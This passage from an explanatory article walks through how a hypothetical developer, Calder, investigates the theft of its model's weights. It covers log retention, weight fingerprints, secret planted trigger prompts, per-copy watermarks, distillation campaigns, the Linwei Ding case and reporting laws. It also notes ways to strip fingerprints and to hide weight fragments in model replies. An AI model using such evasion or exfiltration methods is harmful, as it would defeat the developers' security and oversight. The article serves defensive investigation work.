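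Habryka was reasoning from how data centres normally work, without inside evidence, and such an order seems unlikely at a company whose business depends on its customers' trust. But his point about records is a good one. If a provider's employee stole the weights, the developer would have to investigate using the provider's logs, as Microsoft's customers had to use Microsoft's in 2023. Attestation helps because the hardware signs the statement and the developer can keep its own copy, but it doesn't record who was near the machine.

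### What the records cost

Storage is not a serious obstacle. If the 2,000 daily loads in the earlier example each produce 200 log entries of 1 kB, the read log grows by 400 MB a day. Over three and a half years, it would reach about 512 GB and cost less than $1 a month to store in the archive priced earlier. Network records take more space, but the developer can keep hourly totals for years and delete the detailed records sooner.

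The burden on researchers is harder to measure. Waiting for a colleague's approval slows down someone who studies the model's internals all day much more than someone who needs the weights once a month. In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototypes to test how much isolation slowed down work, and it planned to move some serving systems into isolated environments soon. Its roadmap does not include the test results. Thiergart and colleagues say that their limit on transfers might make it infeasible to train one model across several sites.

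Weight records also won't protect a developer's ideas. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that someone can pass on a valuable training technique in a brief conversation. Recording every conversation to catch this would intrude on employees' privacy and produce much weaker evidence than weight records do. Comprehensive records of development work can show what each person does all day, so they need the same access limits as other sensitive logs. Records of requests for weights and keys reveal much less about employees' private lives and are easier to justify keeping for years.

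Recording access to the weights is mostly a separate matter from customers' privacy. Anthropic offers many customers "zero data retention" terms, under which it doesn't keep their prompts or the model's replies. According to ai.rud.is, it is moving towards keeping this data for 30 days for its most capable models, to detect misuse that develops over many requests. Under either arrangement, a developer can still record which machines and employees read the weights, and how many bytes left the building.

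If an intruder hides pieces of the weights in the model's replies, an investigator could learn from a record of times and sizes that the replies were unusually long, but would need the text itself to look for hidden data. A developer that has promised not to keep the text could run an automatic check for hidden data before deleting it, and keep only the result.

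## Investigating a suspected theft of model weights

Calder, a hypothetical developer, sells access to Heron, a model with a trillion parameters that takes up 1 TB. On 3 November, a customer tells Calder that a cheap new service gives answers very similar to Heron's, including an odd mistake about tides. Any theft of the weights may have happened eight months earlier, and many of Calder's records are already gone.

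| Record | Retention period | What survives on 3 November |
|---|---|---|
| Reads of the weights and key releases | 3 years | Everything |
| Hourly totals of outgoing data | 2 years | Everything |
| Logins | 180 days | From 7 May |
| Programs run on each machine | 90 days | From 5 August |
| Individual network flows | 30 days | From 4 October |

Calder has to find out whether the model is Heron, which copy leaked, when and how it left, whose access the thief used, and who directed the theft.

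### Is it the same model?

If Calder can get the suspect's weights, it can compare them with its own. A matching file hash would settle the question at once, but the thief has probably converted or retrained the model. *EverTracer* (2025), a paper on tracing stolen language models, lists several measures that tolerate small changes. One is the cosine similarity of the two sets of weights, a and b, each written out as a long list of numbers:

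cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Identical lists score 1. Two unrelated lists of n numbers that average zero typically score within about 1/√n of 0. For a billion numbers, that is within about 0.00003, so a score of 0.98 would be overwhelming evidence of a common origin. That origin could be an open-weight model that both companies started from, so Calder has to rule this out before concluding that the weights were stolen.

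The comparison also works only if both models store their numbers in the same order. Someone can reorder a model's internal units without changing its behaviour, which makes the cosine score collapse. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025) avoids this by using the standard deviation (the spread) of the numbers in each block of weights, which doesn't depend on their order. The paper presents this as a fingerprint that survives further training, and reports evidence that Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE may derive from Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 14B, which Huawei denied. A match is a good reason to investigate further but a weak basis for an accusation, because a few dozen spreads are much less evidence than a billion matching numbers, and models with similar designs might have similar spreads anyway.

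A thief can also add layers or widen the existing ones and then train the enlarged model. *FNF* (2026) calls this "weight repackaging" and compares patterns of activity inside the original model and the suspected copy instead of comparing their weights. According to the paper, the comparison can identify a copy even when its size and architecture have changed.

All these methods need access to the suspect model's internals, or at least to the scores it gives each possible next word. In early November, Calder has only an ordinary customer account with the new service. Some tests work through such an account by searching for prompts that make the original model and its copies respond distinctively. *EverTracer* notes that these prompts often look unnatural and that small changes to the input can break the test.

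Calder prepared a different test before the theft. On 24 February it trained Heron to give particular replies to 20 secret prompts. Suppose that an unrelated model has a probability p of giving any one of these replies by chance, independently of the others. The probability of at least k matches among n prompts is:

P(at least k) = Σ C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j), for j from k to n

C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j prompts out of n. If p is 1%, the chance of five or more matches out of 20 is about 1 in 700,000. Calder set its threshold at five matches in advance, and the suspect service produced 11.

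The strength of the result depends on the accuracy of the 1% figure, which Calder should measure by trying the prompts on many unrelated models. It also depends on how many models Calder checks, because a test that wrongly flags 1 in 100 unrelated models would produce about 20 false matches in a search of 2,000 public models. Calder also needs to show that it didn't choose the prompts after seeing the suspect's replies, which it can do if it gave a digest of the prompts and replies to a timestamping service in February.

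If the suspect had failed the test, Calder could not have ruled out theft, because retraining can erase planted replies and the service might filter unusual prompts. A fingerprint that survives ordinary retraining may still fail against a thief who deliberately tries to remove it. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) addresses this problem.

### Stolen weights or copied answers

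Distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's outputs, could explain some of the resemblance without any theft of files. The new model has its own weights but can pick up the original's style and some of its mistakes, including the one about tides. Developers often distil their own models to make cheaper versions. Distilling a competitor's model may breach the competitor's terms of service, but it doesn't require breaking into their network.

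The secret prompts help Calder distinguish copied weights from distillation. Customers had no reason to send these prompts, so a model trained on Heron's ordinary replies would have had almost no chance to learn the planted answers. The eleven matches are therefore strong evidence of copied weights. If the suspect model had shared only Heron's style, distillation would have been more likely, and Calder would have needed to search different records.

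In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. That is an average of about 670 exchanges per account, so checking each account separately could easily have missed the campaigns. Anthropic looked for patterns across accounts, such as tens of thousands of similar prompts aimed at the same narrow skill.

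| Developer | Exchanges | Evidence Anthropic described |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Synchronised traffic, shared payment methods, and request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request metadata, details of the servers used, and timing that matched its public product plans |

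Anthropic used request metadata, which is information that accompanies a prompt, such as details of the account and the program that sent it. It also compared internet addresses and, in some cases, got confirmation from other companies that had seen the same behaviour. The accounts only received text, so none of this evidence came from logs of who had read Claude's weights.

Anthropic attributed all three campaigns with high confidence. The metadata that led to particular researchers sounds like the best evidence, while the match with MiniMax's product plans would be weak on its own. The attribution is plausible, but outsiders can't check it properly because Anthropic didn't publish the underlying records. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accused, and it used the post to argue for export controls on chips.

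Resellers make this kind of attribution harder. Anthropic described one network of more than 20,000 accounts that mixed the campaigns' requests with those of unrelated customers, so finding an account in the network doesn't prove that a particular developer used it. In September 2026, NSA, CISA and the FBI warned in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* that some intermediaries automatically obscure users' metadata. Investigators may then need the reseller's customer and payment records, which a reseller abroad has little reason to hand over.

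### Which copy left

In December the police obtain a disk image from the company that rents servers to the suspect service. Calder compares the weights on it directly with its own, and they match. Calder then needs to determine which of its copies the thief took.

A fingerprint shared by every copy of Heron can't answer this, so Calder had also marked each copy. In the copy for each site, it changed a million weights very slightly, some up and some down, in a secret pattern unique to that site. To look for a pattern, it calculates:

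score = Σ s(i) × (x(i) − w(i)) / (σ × √n)

Here w(i) is a weight in the unmarked original, x(i) is the same weight in the suspect copy, and s(i) is +1 or −1 according to the pattern. The number of marked weights is n, and σ is the typical size of later changes to them from retraining or conversion. The right pattern gives a score of about √n × ε/σ, where ε is the size of the mark, while a wrong pattern gives a score near 0, rarely beyond 4 in either direction. Even if the mark is only 1% as large as the later changes, a million marked weights give a score of about 1,000 × 0.01, or 10.

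The suspect scores 9.7 for the copy in Calder's evaluation cluster, where staff test the model, and between −2 and 2 for the other copies. Calder can therefore focus on that cluster instead of searching its whole network and its partners' networks.

This calculation assumes that the later changes are unrelated to the pattern and that Calder can line up the two sets of weights. Calder also needs the suspect's files, because differences this small won't show in the model's replies. A thief who has two differently marked copies could compare them to find some of the marks. To identify copies through a customer account, Calder would have to plant different secret replies in each copy. That takes extra training, so it is practical for only a handful of sites.

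Public examples of marked weights are rare. In January 2024 Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked an older Mistral model. He described the leaked copy as watermarked, but didn't explain what the mark could be used to identify.

Without marks, Calder could still compare the suspect model with different versions of Heron. Heron learned the planted replies on 24 February, so the thief must have copied it on or after that date. If the suspect model matched the 24 February version more closely than later ones, Calder could look first at the places that held that version.

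### When and by what route

Calder now knows that the copy left the evaluation cluster between 24 February and 3 November. Its logs contain 214 complete reads of that copy during the period, and a recorded test soon followed all but one, at 02:14 on 3 March. In that case, the key service released the decryption key and the machine loaded the model, but nobody ran a test.

The hourly totals of outgoing data rose in the same week. For 90 days from 4 March, the cluster sent out an average of 463 MB an hour more than before. The extra data adds up to 1 TB, the size of the model. Calder can reasonably conclude that the thief copied the weights on 3 March and sent them out slowly over the network until early June.

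The surviving records don't show where the data went. The individual flow records would have included the receiving addresses, but the last ones from the transfer expired in early July. Calder's internet provider may have kept its own records longer and is worth asking, but the chances are poor six months after the transfer ended.

If the hourly totals were missing too, Calder would still have the record of the suspicious read, but it would not know whether the weights had left over the network or on a portable drive, and would have to check its records of removable disks. If only the read log were missing, the rise in traffic would be much harder to interpret, because a new backup system might produce the same increase. Without either record, Calder could say only that the copy left the cluster at some time in those eight months. It would have to consider every possible route, much as Microsoft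 had to after it failed to establish how Storm-0558 got its signing key.

### Whose access the thief used

The read log lists the account of an engineer called Marek, but this does not prove that he was using it. Calder deleted the login record at the end of August, so investigators can't see which address the session came from or whether it began on his laptop. Building records show that Marek left the office at 19:40 the previous evening, but he often works from home.

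Some evidence may survive elsewhere. A February backup of Marek's laptop might contain malware that steals access tokens, which would make an outside intruder much more likely. Calder can also ask the colleague who approved the request what reason Marek gave her, or whether someone else had also used her account. If these leads fail, Calder can say which account was used but should not accuse anyone of the theft.

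Investigators had far better evidence in the case of Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer. The case concerned trade secrets about AI chips, network cards and data centre software, not model weights, but it is the most useful public example of an insider investigation at an AI company because court records describe the evidence in detail.

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), Ding uploaded confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023. He copied the contents into the Notes program on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs, and uploaded the PDFs. Google monitored and logged certain transfers, but prosecutors said this method helped him avoid immediate detection. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* gives the government's total as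 1,255 documents.

Google detected a later upload, in which Ding sent more files to a second personal account on 2 December 2023 while in China. When a Google investigator questioned him about it on 8 December, he said he wanted evidence of his own work. He signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential material, but did not mention the earlier uploads.

Google found those only three weeks later, on about 29 December, after learning that Ding had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a Chinese start-up. It cut off his network access, locked his laptop remotely and searched his past activity. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, trial evidence showed that he downloaded the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned. He gave notice on 26 December, so the download came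 after his interview. If Google had searched his full history on 8 December, it might have stopped him.

The search worked because Google still had old logs. The first of the 2022–23 uploads was 587 days before the discovery and the last was 241 days before it. If Google had kept logs for only 180 days, it would have found none of them, and if it had kept them for a year, it would have missed the first seven months of uploads.

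Building records falsely placed Ding in his California office on 4, 6 and 8 December, when he was in China. Google's camera footage, which was independent of the badge records, showed another employee scanning his badge, and that employee told Google that Ding had asked for this. Google also had an automatic alert for staff whose badge and login appeared in different places, a comparison that can expose a false record.

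Google retrieved Ding's work laptop and phone on 4 January 2024. The FBI searched his home two days later, one day before his one-way flight to Beijing, and seized his electronic devices. A second warrant on 13 January gave agents the contents of both personal accounts. The first account contained more than 1,000 of Google's confidential files, so investigators had both the upload logs and the stolen files.

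### Who directed the theft

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The espionage counts required proof that he intended or knew that his conduct would benefit China's government. On 20 August the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage counts for insufficient evidence of this, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He upheld the theft counts.

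The dates in the logs had become central to the argument. Prosecutors had evidence that Ding wanted to work with Chinese state bodies, including an application to a government talent programme in which he promised to help China build better computing infrastructure. But that evidence came from the autumn and winter of 2023, after the charged uploads had ended in the spring. Prosecutors argued that he could have had the plan since May 2022. At a hearing before the ruling, Chhabria called this a "real stretch". The December download was much closer to the evidence of intent, but Chhabria told prosecutors they had not presented it to the jury as the theft.

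On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, with restitution of nearly $190,000, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage counts, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the State Department imposed sanctions, which do not require a jury verdict, on his start-up and four other Chinese companies.

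Investigators could tell from Google's logs what Ding took and when, but they needed his presentations, applications and messages to establish what he intended. When the intruder is an outsider, investigators may not have a suspect whose messages they can search.

In Calder's case, the company behind the suspect service claims it bought the model from a broker and didn't know it was Heron. That could be true, because a model's weights stay the same however many people pass them on. The fingerprint proves the model came from Calder, and the mark shows which copy it was, but neither identifies who took it. To connect the company with the theft, investigators would need evidence such as payments to the broker before 3 March, messages about the evaluation cluster, or a server used by both the company and the intruder.

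If none of that turns up, Calder can still prove that the company is running its model and try to get the service shut down, but it won't have the evidence to claim that the company ordered the theft. Any claim about a government needs still more evidence. In their warning about distillation, the American agencies wrote only that the companies had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", not that the government had directed them.

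### Thefts on the public record

As of early December 2026, no theft of a leading developer's most advanced weights appears to have been publicly confirmed. Other models have leaked. Somebody posted Meta's LLaMA online in 2023, about a week after the company began sharing it with approved researchers, and a Mistral model leaked in 2024. Both companies had already given the weights to outsiders, so neither leak required a break-in at the developer.

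*The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* (Harjas, 2026) describes how the security start-up Hacktron took control of two OpenAI employees' accounts in July. Harjas concludes that a state could easily steal the laboratories' secrets. The break-in supports his general worry, but it doesn't show that an intruder could copy model weights, which may have further protections.

The lack of known thefts is only weak evidence that none has happened. A thief who runs a model privately may never give the developer a reason to investigate, and a developer that discovers a theft may not disclose it. In July 2026, KQED reported that no law then in force required AI developers to disclose containment failures to the public the way California requires companies to disclose data breaches.

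Under the EU's voluntary code, Calder would have five days to report the theft to the authorities after learning that its model was involved, even if nobody had been hurt. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life. But a theft of weights counts as such an incident only if it results in death or injury, so Calder might not have to report the theft as one.

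New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 and has a 72-hour reporting deadline. The version that legislators passed in 2025 covered a theft of weights that showed an increased risk of critical harm. Later amendments brought the act closer to California's law, so it may not cover a theft that has not yet hurt anyone.

Neither the EU code nor the two state laws appear to set a retention period for the access logs an investigation would depend on. In June, Calder could have deleted its record of the 3 March read and still met the EU code's reporting deadline in November.
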